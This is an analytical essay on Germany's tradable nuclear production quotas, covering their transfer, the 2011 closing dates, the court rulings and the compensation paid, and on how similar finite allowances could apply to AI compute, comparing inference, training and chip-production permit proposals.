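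Gerd Jaeger of RWE Power also said openly in early 2010 that Biblis A would run at 40 to 50% of full load at weekends, because the company did not want the reactor to exhaust its quota before the government had decided. Cutting output at weekends was a cheap way to save quota, since demand for electricity is lower then.

The table compares five reactors with their reference volumes. The averages are calculated from the quota each had used.

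| Reactor | Period | Average output (TWh a year) | Reference volume (TWh a year) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblis A | 2000 to 2009 | 5.8 | 8.2 | −30% |
| Biblis B | 2000 to 2010 | 7.3 | 8.5 | −14% |
| Neckarwestheim 1 | 2000 to October 2010 | 5.3 | 6.1 | −13% |
| Brunsbüttel | 2000 to June 2007 | 4.9 | 5.0 | −1% |
| Krümmel | 2000 to June 2007 | 9.3 | 9.2 | +1% |

Brunsbüttel and Krümmel do not look like cases of strategic delay. Both produced at a normal rate until the summer of 2007 and almost nothing afterwards, and Brunsbüttel at least could not restart without the state's approval. In its judgment on the later law, *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 6. Dezember 2016* (2016), the Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) found no evidence that Krümmel's owners had deliberately undermined the phase-out. It added that operators had been entitled to plan around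 a law that set volumes but no dates, so they had no duty to hurry. By that reasoning, EnBW and RWE broke no rule either.

They also had a strong commercial motive. In the spring of 2009, Neckarwestheim 1 had about 6 TWh left. If the reactor was still open when a new law passed, EnBW stood to gain several more years of production. The 2010 law gave the reactor 51 TWh.

### The volumes added in 2010

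The new government kept the phase-out but wanted to use nuclear power for longer as a "bridge" to renewable energy. The Deutscher Bundestag bill of 2010 extended reactor lifetimes by twelve years on average, giving eight more years to reactors that had started by the end of 1980 and fourteen to younger ones.

Parliament again expressed the extension in terawatt-hours, adding a column to Annex 3 that gave the seventeen remaining reactors 1,804.28 TWh, equal to more than two thirds of the total the 2002 law had distributed. Biblis A received 68.62 TWh, Krümmel 124.16 TWh and Emsland 142.33 TWh. For the oldest plants, this came to nearly the same output per year as the formula of 2000 had assumed, and for the youngest, about a tenth less.

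Operators could transfer the new volumes under the same rules as the old ones, but they had to use up a reactor's 2002 quota, including anything transferred to it, before using its new volume. This order made little difference as long as operators expected to use both. It became important a few months later, when parliament cancelled the new volumes but let operators keep the 2002 quotas, because nearly all the electricity generated in the meantime had been counted against the 2002 quotas.

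The companies paid for the extension in part through a contract they signed with the federal government on 10 January 2011, which required them to contribute to an energy and climate fund. They had to make non-refundable advance payments from 2011, and from 2017 they would owe a payment for every megawatt-hour (MWh) of the additional volumes they fed into the grid.

An auction would have set a market price for the right to generate. *Möglichkeiten der Abschöpfung von zusätzlichen Gewinnen der Atomwirtschaft zugunsten der Länder* (2010), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), raised legal doubts about an auction because the state would not be allocating a naturally scarce good. The government negotiated instead, so nobody learned what operators would have bid.

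### Closing dates on top of the quotas

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Within days the federal and state governments took Germany's seven oldest reactors off the grid for three months. The law of 31 July 2011 then deleted the column of additional volumes and restored the 2002 quotas. It also gave every reactor a final date, which the 2002 law had avoided.

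Eight reactors, the seven oldest and Krümmel, lost the right to generate on 6 August 2011, when the law came into force. Each of the other nine had to close when it used up its quota or reached a fixed date, whichever came first. The dates were the end of 2015 for Grafenrheinfeld, 2017 for Gundremmingen B, 2019 for Philippsburg 2, 2021 for Grohnde, Gundremmingen C and Brokdorf, and 2022 for Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2.

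The operators that had waited for a friendlier government gained very little. Neckarwestheim 1 ran on its additional volume for about two months, until the shutdown in March, and Biblis A never began using its own.

Operators could still transfer the 2002 quota of a closed reactor to one that was running. The table shows the quota that remained on 6 August 2011, using figures the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) took from the official register.

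| Reactor | Owner | 2002 quota left (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Mülheim-Kärlich | RWE | 99.15 |
| Krümmel | Vattenfall and E.ON | 88.25 |
| Unterweser | E.ON | 11.20 |
| Brunsbüttel | Vattenfall and E.ON | 11.00 |
| Philippsburg 1 | EnBW | 8.45 |
| Biblis B | RWE | 7.82 |
| Biblis A | RWE | 2.19 |
| Isar 1 | E.ON | 2.02 |
| Total | | 230.09 |

Mülheim-Kärlich and Krümmel together held 81% of the unused quota. RWE had transferred 8.10 TWh of Mülheim-Kärlich's original 107.25 TWh to Biblis B, which still had 7.82 TWh left. If Biblis B used its own quota first, RWE had generated only about 0.3 TWh of electricity from the Mülheim-Kärlich quota in eleven years.

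### Too little time to use the quota

Under the 2002 law, any running reactor could use as much extra quota as its owner was willing to buy, because more quota let it run longer. Once closing dates were set, a reactor could use extra quota only if its own quota would run out before its closing date.

At Emsland, for example, that margin was small. At the 11.24 TWh a year assumed in the original formula, the plant could generate 258.5 TWh in the 23 years from January 2000 to the end of 2022, 28 TWh more than its own quota. At its reference volume of 10.65 TWh a year, the margin would be only 15 TWh. Lowering expected output by about 5% therefore cuts the room for outside quota nearly in half.

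The court asked the parties how much quota each company could use in its own plants, counting shared plants according to ownership. Their forecasts differed because they assumed different rates of output. The table combines the figures for the two companies that could use more quota than they had and the two that had more than they could use.

| Forecast and assumed output | Spare room at E.ON and EnBW (TWh) | Unusable quota at RWE and Vattenfall (TWh) | Left over even if every gap is filled (TWh) |
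|---|---|---|---|
| RWE: average since each plant opened | 47.6 | 88.7 | 41.2 |
| RWE: average since 2000 | 52.2 | 84.1 | 31.9 |
| Greenpeace: average of 2009 and 2010 | 61.2 | 81.7 | 20.5 |
| Federal government: reference volume plus 5.5% | 68.0 | 82.9 | 14.9 |

In every forecast, more quota was for sale than the buyers could use. The government's forecast was the most optimistic because the government assumed the generous output that the negotiators had agreed in 2000, but it still left about 15 TWh that no reactor could use.

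The value of a leftover quota depended on which company held it. Krümmel is the clearest example because E.ON and Vattenfall each owned half of it. E.ON could use its half of the leftover 88.25 TWh at reactors such as Grohnde and Isar 2. Vattenfall had almost nowhere to use its half. According to the allocation in the judgment, it held half of Krümmel's quotas, two thirds of Brunsbüttel's and a fifth of Brokdorf's, and of these reactors only Brokdorf could still run. Vattenfall's half of the Krümmel quota was therefore nearly worthless unless the company could sell it.

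Krümmel would have needed about nine and a half years at its reference volume to use its remaining quota. It began commercial operation in 1984, later than Grafenrheinfeld, which parliament allowed to run until 2015. The court found no good reason for putting Krümmel in the first group of plants to close.

Brunsbüttel's leftover quota was much smaller, but it made Vattenfall's position worse because it had the same few potential buyers. In all, the company could not use about 46 TWh of its quota, roughly 30% of its original allocation and about two thirds of what it had left at the end of 2010.

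RWE could use about half of the Mülheim-Kärlich quota in three of its own reactors, Emsland and the two Gundremmingen units. The rest could go only to Isar 2, Brokdorf and Neckarwestheim 2, the other reactors still on the list of permitted recipients. The 2011 law had removed Biblis B from that list.

### Why the 2002 quotas had more protection

RWE, E.ON, Vattenfall and Krümmel's operating company challenged the 2011 law. In December 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament could cancel the 2010 additions without paying for the lost volumes, but it objected that the law left RWE and Vattenfall with older quotas they could not use. Neither kind of quota was property in its own right, but the court treated them differently because parliament had granted them for different reasons.

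Owners had built the plants largely with their own money, and the 2002 quotas compensated them for losing their unlimited right to run the plants. In the court's view, the quotas therefore shared the plants' protection. They were also part of a transitional arrangement that was meant to give the companies something to rely on. Parliament may cut such an arrangement short only if it expects serious harm to important public interests from continuing it, not merely because political opinion has changed.

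The drafters of the 2002 law had left closing dates open only "at the present time". Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that this wording reserved, at most, a right to add dates later, and that any later dates would still have to respect the value of the quotas. It gave the Mülheim-Kärlich quota even stronger protection because RWE had given up a claim for money in exchange for it.

Parliament had granted the 2010 additions for reasons of energy, climate and economic policy, not as compensation for any earlier restriction. The additions had also been in force for only about three months before the first shutdowns, too short for companies to plan around them. The companies argued that the additions partly restored their old unlimited licences, but the court found nothing in the law to support this. Their payments into the fund would have been a stronger argument, but the court treated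 those as a matter for the fund contract.

The court required only that the law let the companies use essentially all of their 2002 quotas. RWE and Vattenfall could not do so, while E.ON and EnBW had more capacity than they needed, and the court saw no sufficient reason for the unequal treatment.

### Why selling to a competitor was not enough

The federal government could have replied that RWE and Vattenfall should sell the quotas they could not use, since quotas were transferable. The court accepted this argument for transfers within a corporate group. If one subsidiary sells quota cheaply to another, the profit stays within the group and the owner loses nothing.

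RWE and Vattenfall had only two competitors to which they could sell their quotas, and one of them, E.ON, accounted for between two thirds and three quarters of the demand. The buyers could not take everything on offer and would buy only if it was profitable, so they could largely dictate the price. The court concluded that such a sale was not a fully reasonable way for RWE and Vattenfall to use their quotas.

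This argument is convincing, and timing strengthens it. A buyer with its own quota could wait until it had nearly run out. The sellers faced a market that shrank every year and would disappear when the last reactor closed. RWE and Vattenfall also had to compete with each other. Even a small surplus could push the price down sharply, because a seller left with unsold quota at the end would get nothing for it.

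The court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to repair the law. Parliament could have let some reactors run longer, but the government preferred to pay. The Bundesumweltministerium's *Entwurf eines Sechzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2018) proposed compensation after 2022 for quota that the companies had failed to sell despite serious efforts on reasonable terms. The amount would depend on the average market price of electricity from August 2011 to the end of 2022, minus the expected cost of generating it and an allowance for the business risks the companies had avoided. The ministry expected the compensation to cost in the upper hundreds of millions of euros.

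The proposal made bargaining harder. A seller that expected compensation from the state had little reason to accept a much lower price from a competitor, but if it asked for too much, the state could accuse it of not trying to sell.

### The sales from Krümmel to E.ON

E.ON's nuclear subsidiary, PreussenElektra, went to court to get some of Krümmel's quota for its remaining reactors. It claimed it was entitled to at least 10 TWh for free, presumably because E.ON owned half of Krümmel. Vattenfall would transfer quota only for a reasonable price, and argued that the Atomic Energy Act required operators to market their leftover volumes on reasonable terms.

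In 2019 the two companies reached a partial settlement that let Grohnde keep running without waiting for a judgment. They transferred 10 TWh of quota from Krümmel to Grohnde, and PreussenElektra paid for it on the condition that it would get the money back if it won the main case. Because the payment was provisional, it is poor evidence of what the quota was worth.

The Constitutional Court ruled in September 2020 that the 2018 compensation law had never come into force, according to the Bundesumweltministerium's *Referentenentwurf für ein Achtzehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), the draft of its replacement. The court also criticised how the law limited compensation to Vattenfall's ownership shares, two thirds of Brunsbüttel's quota and half of Krümmel's. This limit could have left part of the unused quota uncompensated, to the benefit of the federal budget.

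The government then negotiated with all four companies and signed a contract with them on 25 March 2021 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs*, 2021). According to the Bundesumweltministerium's summary of the terms, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, E.ON and Vattenfall resolved the ownership question by dividing the leftover quotas of Krümmel and Brunsbüttel according to their shares, and each could use its part without paying the other. They also reversed the financial effects of their earlier paid transfers.

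E.ON thus received for free the kind of quota it had previously paid for. It also bought 13 TWh of quota from Vattenfall's half of Krümmel at €13.92 per MWh.

### What the state paid

The federal government valued the unused quota at €33.22 per MWh and paid RWE and Vattenfall that amount for everything they could neither use nor sell. Vattenfall sold 13 TWh to E.ON for less than that, so the government paid it the difference of €19.30 per MWh.

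The table uses the more exact volumes from the 2021 draft. The totals for the two parts of Krümmel's quota are calculated from the volumes and rates.

| Quota | Volume (TWh) | Paid by E.ON (€ per MWh) | Paid by the state (€ per MWh) | State total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mülheim-Kärlich, RWE | 25.90 | None | 33.22 | 860.4 |
| Brunsbüttel, Vattenfall's share | 7.33 | None | 33.22 | 243.6 |
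| Krümmel, Vattenfall's unsold share | 28.02 | None | 33.22 | 930.9 |
| Krümmel, sold by Vattenfall to E.ON | 13.00 | 13.92 | 19.30 | 250.9 |
| Total | 74.26 | | | 2,285.8 |

The state also paid €142.5 million for investments that EnBW, E.ON and RWE had made because they relied on the 2010 extension. In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits over the 2011 law, including an international arbitration case, and gave up the right to bring new ones.

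The draft barred further transfer of most of the compensated quota, so that no company could take the money and still use the quota. The one exception allowed EnBW to acquire up to 2 TWh of Krümmel's quota for Neckarwestheim 2 towards the end of 2022, and EnBW would pay the state €13.92 for each MWh it generated.

By then the quotas were losing their purpose. In December 2022 parliament extended the operation of Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2 until 15 April 2023. BASE notes that the extension applied regardless of how much electricity the reactors had generated or how much quota they had received through transfers.

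### Compensation in kind

In 2002 the government compensated the plant owners with production quotas, which cost the federal budget nothing directly. The state eventually paid cash for 74 TWh, less than 3% of the volume it had distributed, so by this measure the quotas worked well as a substitute for money. It had to pay because parliament had since imposed shutdown dates that left two companies unable to use all their quotas.

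But permission to produce is less reliable compensation than cash. Two decades after RWE settled for quota at Mülheim-Kärlich, it had to accept money for about a quarter of that quota. Vattenfall lost the use of most of its remaining quota when Krümmel closed, although it still held the quota itself.

The gap between €13.92 and €33.22 is consistent with the court's worry that buyers could dictate the price, since E.ON paid only 42% of the value that the state accepted. But Vattenfall had no reason to hold out for more, because the state made up the difference. The government stood to gain from a higher price, since every extra euro from E.ON would have saved it a euro, but it also wanted E.ON to agree to the whole settlement. An independent buyer might therefore have offered more or less than €13.92.

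The figure of €33.22 is a similarly limited guide to what the quota was worth. The government paid it partly to end years of litigation, which would have justified paying more than the quota's value. But the ministry had noted in 2018 that the constitution did not necessarily require full compensation, which could have justified paying less. The settlement cost at least twice what the ministry had expected that year, which shows how uncertain the valuation was.

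### Why these prices do not show the value in 2002

Electricity prices are one reason. Germany created the legal basis for trading carbon dioxide allowances in 2004, and generators then added the value of these allowances to the price of electricity, according to parliament's research service. Nuclear plants emitted almost no carbon dioxide, so they received the higher price without the extra cost. The negotiators of 2000 could not have assumed these profits, because the carbon market did not yet exist. In 2008 the Öko-Institut, an environmental research organisation, calculated the profits from longer operation at electricity prices of €70 to €85 per MWh.

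The quotas had no single value per MWh in 2002, because their value depended on when they would bring in money as well as on which plants could use them. At an interest rate of 8%, a company that expected in 2002 to receive €33.22 in 2021 would have valued that payment at about €7.70. Waiting would have reduced the value very little for quota that a reactor could use within a year or two.

The quotas had no expiry dates in 2002, but parliament later added them. The 2021 payments covered only the quotas left after the companies had used or transferred all they could, so those quotas are a poor sample of the whole.

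Except at Mülheim-Kärlich, the 2002 quotas only limited a right that the owners already had, and they cost the owners the profit on electricity beyond the limit. None of the later prices measures that loss. At €33.22 per MWh, the full 2,623 TWh would be worth €87 billion, but the law did not give the owners that amount.

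## Three proposals for tradable allowances in AI computing

Germany's quotas limited electricity, which the operators already metered and sold by the kilowatt-hour. AI computing has no unit that works as well. Of three proposals published in 2026, one would limit the computing used to answer customers' questions, another the training of large models, and the third the production of new chips.

### Chips, hours and operations

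A regulator could count AI chips, the hours they run or the arithmetic they do. Arithmetic is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Chips are the easiest to count, but a new chip does more arithmetic in an hour than an old one. The number of operations is also an uncertain guide to the result's value, because a better-designed model can give the same answer with fewer operations. By contrast, a kilowatt-hour was equally useful to a customer whether it came from the Obrigheim reactor or the Emsland one.

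Developers train a model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task. Training a particular model is mostly a one-off expense, while the cost of inference grows with use.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that training a leading language model takes close to 10²⁷ operations, and that a model with half a trillion parameters needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ for a typical question and answer. They put OpenAI's traffic at 2.5 billion prompts a day. Answering that many for a year would take about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly as many as one such training run.

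Converting operations into a number of chips is easy to get wrong. Bornstein and Bedi put the top speed of the H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, at 133.8 trillion operations a second and assume that it runs at half that speed. One chip would then need 12 seconds to answer a question, but they give 3 seconds and use that figure to estimate that OpenAI needs at least 120,000 such chips.

AI companies also use many chips for research that customers never see. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a company's computing between serving customers, safety research, and capability research, which makes models more powerful. He cites one leading developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers.

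### A yearly allowance for inference

Marco Bornstein, an independent researcher, and Amrit Singh Bedi of the University of Central Florida want to reduce the energy AI uses and help universities and small companies compete. They propose a yearly limit on the computing power that companies use for consumer inference. Training would be exempt, because they think a limit on all computing would be too harsh on research. Only companies that perform more than a certain number of operations would have to take part.

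The government would give each company free allowances according to a formula borrowed from carbon trading:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

In carbon trading, output might be tonnes of steel, and the benchmark would be the carbon dioxide an efficient steelworks emits per tonne. For AI, output is the number of operations a company performs, and the benchmark is the energy an efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the government could raise it for companies that use clean power or lower it for those that broke the rules the year before.

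Suppose a company performs 100 units of computing, the benchmark is 1 unit of energy for each, and the assistance factor is 1. The company receives 100 allowances. If it needs only 0.8 units of energy per unit of computing, it uses 80 allowances and can sell the other 20. A company that needs 1.25 units of energy has to buy 25 more allowances or do less computing. Companies can save unused allowances for later years, and those that exceed their allowances pay heavy penalties.

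The formula does not fix the total number of allowances. If every company doubled its computing, the government would eventually issue twice as many. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, which they say would reduce the number of operations. But if the benchmark and the energy needed per operation both fall by 20%, companies can do as much computing as before. In their own example, Google cut emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, yet emissions from AI kept rising because people used it more.

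The way the government measures output could weaken the incentive further. Bornstein and Bedi mention the two-year rolling average used in European carbon trading. Under that rule, a company of benchmark efficiency that used one extra allowance today would get half an allowance back in each of the next two years, so it would lose little by computing more.

### What the proof shows

Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company would use fewer operations under their system than without it. They assume that more computing improves a model's performance, but by less and less. If x is the number of operations, k sets how quickly performance improves and each operation costs a, the company chooses x to maximise

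−x^(−k) − ax

The company's best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Under the trading system, it can sell the right to an unused operation at a price b. Each operation it performs therefore costs a + b, so its best choice falls to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)).

For example, if k = 1 and a and b are both 0.01, the company cuts its computing from 10 units to about 7.1. If its free allowance covered more than about 8.3 units, the company would be better off than without the system, because it could sell the allowance it did not need.

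The proof is correct, but it shows little more than that companies use less of something when it costs more. A tax of b on each operation would have the same effect. The size of the allowance does not affect how much computing the company does, because the paper assumes that the company can trade allowances at a fixed price.

A market might not produce such a price. If every company were like the one in the example and received allowances for 10 units, all of them would want to sell and none would want to buy. The price would fall to zero, and they would all go back to using 10 units. Saving allowances for later might support the price, but the one-year model leaves saving out. To reduce computing reliably, the government would have to issue fewer allowances than companies want to use.

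### Objections to limiting only inference

Bornstein and Bedi discuss two objections: regulation could slow growth and innovation, and a country that limits its AI companies could fall behind its rivals in military power. They answer the first by pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built efficient models while American export rules restricted its access to chips. This is some evidence that scarcity encourages efficiency, but DeepSeek is only one company, and a shortage of chips is different from a price on inference.

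A more serious problem is that companies could move their chips to other work. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. A limit on consumer inference would let such a company use more of that pool for capability research. This shift would undo some of the energy savings, and it would be a bigger problem for a government that wanted to slow the development of more powerful models. The limit would cover at most 27% of spending on computing at the developer whose accounts Gan cites.

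The energy involved also looks small by the paper's figures. At 0.34 watt-hours per prompt, OpenAI's 2.5 billion daily prompts would use about 0.31 TWh a year, roughly an eighth of the small Obrigheim reactor's annual output. Longer answers and newer models may use far more, and other companies would add to the total. Still, data centres worldwide used about 415 TWh for all purposes in 2024, so the case for limiting consumer inference depends mostly on how much it grows.

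### Permits for high-stakes training

Joel Christoph proposes a limit on training instead. The World Economic Forum describes him as a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who studies market-based tools such as tradable compute permits. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, he suggests that a regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, based on how much computing they use and signs of what the model can do. The regulator would then limit the total computing available for those runs in each period.

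Regulators already use thresholds of this kind. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ as an emerging standard for additional scrutiny. These thresholds trigger checks, but Christoph's plan would also require developers to hold permits for the computing itself.

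The number of permits needed for a run would depend on a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would provide the evidence for the multiplier, and the regulator would presumably set it, though Christoph does not say so. Developers with stronger safeguards and less risk of misuse would need fewer permits for the same run. A run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations would need permits for 2 × 10²⁶ at a multiplier of 0.5 and for 6 × 10²⁶ at 1.5. A developer could therefore save money by investing in evaluation and security, if permits were expensive enough.

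With the multiplier, the regulator would also no longer be limiting the amount of computing. If better safeguards lowered every developer's multiplier from 1 to 0.5, the same permits would cover twice as much training. That is reasonable if the safeguards halve the risk. But the regulator would have to set the multiplier before the run, when nobody can test the finished model, so evaluators could examine only the developer's safeguards and its earlier models.

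Christoph acknowledges that computing is not itself a harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes the objection more strongly, calling training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and warning against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it. The multiplier partly addresses this objection by adding other evidence, but a permit system relies much more on the measurement than does a threshold that only triggers an evaluation.

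Christoph also worries that developers would split a large run into smaller ones to stay below the threshold, and that governments could use the monitoring for surveillance. He proposes random audits with rising penalties, so that cheating costs more than complying.

The market could also be very small. In 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation* estimated that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. With so few buyers, a rich company could buy permits partly to keep them from a rival. Germany's quota market was similarly thin after 2011.

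### Plan A's permits for new hardware

Plan A, by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors, comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group calls the plan a recommendation and not a prediction. The plan describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040.

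Under that agreement, countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and limit their total production of robots and computing hardware. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the plan's rule that permits to build either are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded".

Plan A's permits would slow growth but still allow a great deal of it, whereas Germany's quotas ended an industry. The plan lets production quadruple each year. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo gives a lower limit of one doubling a year. Over five years, capacity would grow about a thousandfold at the higher rate and 32-fold at the lower one. The plan's American limit for 2032 is 80 million robots and computing equal to 5 billion H100 chips.

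The government would return most of the money to the public. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, a reposted news item, says that each American adult would receive a "Citizen's Dividend" of $45,000 in 2032, paid from permit fees. For about 270 million adults, that would total about $12 trillion a year. The dividend therefore depends on AI making the economy so productive that companies would pay trillions of dollars for permits.

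Growiec and colleagues compare the permits with other ways of sharing income from AI. In their model, selling permits and paying out the revenue works like a tax on machines combined with a basic income. This reduces income inequality, but a small group still owns the machines. They think permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies would have to buy them before building anything. They also expect permits to remain effective longer than a tax on AI services, because in their view hardware will become the scarce resource and AI software will earn a shrinking share of income.

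Their comparison with a tax on machines is inexact, because such a tax would also apply to chips that companies already own, whereas Plan A charges only for building new ones. If the limit made computing scarce, existing chips would become more valuable, and their owners would gain without buying a permit. Growiec and colleagues also assume that humans keep control of AI, so they do not test whether the permits would make that more likely.

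The hardest part may be dividing the limit between countries. Shares based on existing capacity would preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead when the agreement began, while shares based on population would give China about four times as much as the United States. Another political problem, raised in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, is that a government that believed superintelligence was near might take over the AI companies instead of selling them permits.

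A limit on hardware also does not stop researchers from finding methods that need less of it. Ordinary computers could become another way around the limit. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, explains that the plan mainly regulates specialised AI chips. If production of consumer hardware looked likely to reach about twice its current level, the plan suggests tradable permits for that hardware too, or a redesign that makes it unusable for AI training.

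The AI Futures Project has since proposed another way to control the pace of development. According to Gan, the proposal would require companies to use minimum shares of their computing for customers and for safety research, and would set a monthly ceiling on risk. Fixed shares would limit how companies divide their computing, but the amount for each use would still grow as the total grew.

### Giving allowances away or selling them

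Bornstein and Bedi propose giving allowances away, while Christoph and Plan A propose selling them. Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies would move to countries without the system if they had to buy allowances. Free allowances would reduce the cost of staying, although a company that expected to need many more than it received could still leave.

In their model, a company would do the same amount of computing whether the government sold the allowances or gave them away, because a company that uses a free allowance gives up the money it could get by selling it. The choice mainly decides whether companies or the government receive the allowances' value. Under a rolling average, however, giving allowances away would affect how much computing a company does, because computing more today earns it more free allowances later.

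Auctioning the German quotas would have made the owners buy back part of a right they already had. Plan A sells permits for hardware that nobody has built yet, so it takes less from existing owners. Christoph's plan falls in between, because a developer may have bought its chips for a training run that now needs permits. The developer could still use the chips for other work, which would limit the loss.

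An auction favours companies with more money, but free allowances based on past output also favour large companies. Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient firms could earn money by selling allowances. Yet a firm that did 1% of the computing would receive only about 1% of the allowances. Even if it needed 20% less energy than the benchmark, it could sell only 0.2% of all allowances.

| Scheme | What it limits | Who receives allowances | Free or sold | Renewal and expiry |
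|---|---|---|---|---|
| German quotas, 2002 | Total electricity from existing reactors | Reactor owners | Free | Issued once, with no expiry date until 2011 |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for consumer inference | Companies above a size threshold | Free | Issued every year, and companies can save unused allowances |
| Christoph | Risk-weighted computing for high-stakes training | Developers of large models | Auction | A new limit each period, with no stated rule on expiry |
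| Plan A | Production of AI chips and robots | Highest bidders | Auction | A higher limit each year, with no stated rule on unused permits |

### No use of the German precedent

None of the three proposals uses Germany's nuclear phase-out as a model or gives existing chips a finite total of operating rights. No other published proposal appears to do either. Bornstein and Bedi draw on carbon trading in Europe, China, California and South Korea. Christoph uses the European carbon market and the capital rules for banks, and Plan A describes its permits as cap-and-trade. Writers on AI borrow from other parts of nuclear policy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, for example, takes its models from international inspections and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

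Carbon trading suits an activity that governments want to continue with less harm. The government issues companies new allowances every year and can adjust the total. Germany wanted to end nuclear power, so it made a single, fixed allocation of production quotas.

The approach closest to the German quotas is "grandfathering", which Bornstein and Bedi describe but reject. Each company receives allowances based on its past use, and the government reduces them over time. If it cut them by 10% every year, starting from one year of past use, all future allowances would add up to nine years of that use, a finite total much like a reactor's quota. However, companies would receive the allowances in yearly instalments, so they could save them for later but, unlike German operators, could not use future ones early. Bornstein and Bedi prefer their benchmark because they think grandfathering gives companies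 less reason to invest in efficient technology.

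## Could a finite operating allowance replace the surrender of AI chips?

A government that wanted to stop dangerous AI development could take chips from companies and compensate them. It could also copy Germany and let companies run their chips until they had used up a fixed amount of computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that owners keep their chips but put them under permanent inspection.

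### MIRI's plan for existing chips

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe. Their draft agreement would begin with the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a thousandth of Bornstein and Bedi's estimate for a leading model. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

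Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are, so each country would put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into a monitored facility. The draft text allows 120 days for this. An appendix gives a different schedule, in which monitoring starts on the first day for clusters above 10,000 H100s, but finding all the clusters between 16 and 100 H100s may take up to two years.

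A large data centre could stay in place and in private ownership, with inspectors on site. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could also buy chips outright or offer subsidised electricity to owners who cooperated. They note that the US government could take private property for this purpose if it paid compensation.

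Owners would still have to switch off any chip whose activity inspectors could not verify. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a country that broke the agreement might have to give up hardware, and one that withdrew could not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. The notes to an earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, say that gathering chips in known places would make them easier to destroy if a country persisted in violations. The later draft uses "disable" instead of "destroy".

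Immediate surrender of all AI chips would go further than any of this. Scher and colleagues saw one large advantage in it, because a country without chips or chip factories might take a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence, giving others time to intervene. They decided against it because they thought inspectors could verify how owners used their chips, and because the chips were useful for running existing models.

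Their plan is therefore another alternative to an allowance. It lets owners run approved work on monitored chips for as long as the chips last. An allowance would also limit the total amount of work.

### Adapting the German formula

A residual compute allowance would give each owner a finite right to run its existing chips, issued once and never renewed. The German formula needs only small changes:

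allowance = chips × speed × hours of use per year × years left

The regulator would take the hours of use from records from before the scheme was announced. Otherwise owners would run their chips day and night to earn a larger allowance. Germany could pick the five best years out of ten, but many AI chips are too new for that, so a regulator might use the best six months of the past year. Crediting every owner with 80% use instead of 70% would raise the total allowance by 14%.

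The years left depend on a standard life, which Germany set at 32 years for reactors. Scher and colleagues write that AI chips typically have a lifecycle of only a few years, which is too vague for a formula. Negotiators would probably argue about the standard life more than any other number. If a chip's standard life were five years, an extra year would lengthen it by 20%, compared with 3% for a reactor, and would increase the allowance of a chip with two years left by half.

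Companies would also keep buying chips unless the law stopped them. Germany banned new reactors, so the quotas covered every plant that could ever run. A government using a compute allowance would have to ban new AI chips too, or at least issue no new allowances for them. If it only withheld allowances, anyone who bought a new chip would need to get the right to run it from another owner.

### Two companies with 10,000 chips each

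The simplest unit is the compute-hour, one hour of operation by one chip. Suppose two companies, Oldco and Newco, each own 10,000 chips and run them 70% of the time. If the standard life of a chip is five years, Oldco's chips have two years left and Newco's have four. A year has 8,760 hours, so Oldco would receive an allowance of 10,000 × 0.7 × 8,760 × 2, or 122.6 million compute-hours. Newco would receive 245.3 million.

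Suppose that Newco's chips do three times as much work per hour as Oldco's. If each company uses its own allowance, their combined work equals 858.5 million hours on Oldco's type of chip. If Oldco sells its whole allowance to Newco, the faster chips run for all 367.9 million hours and do work equal to 1,103.8 million hours on Oldco's type. The sale raises total work by 29%, although the government has issued no extra hours.

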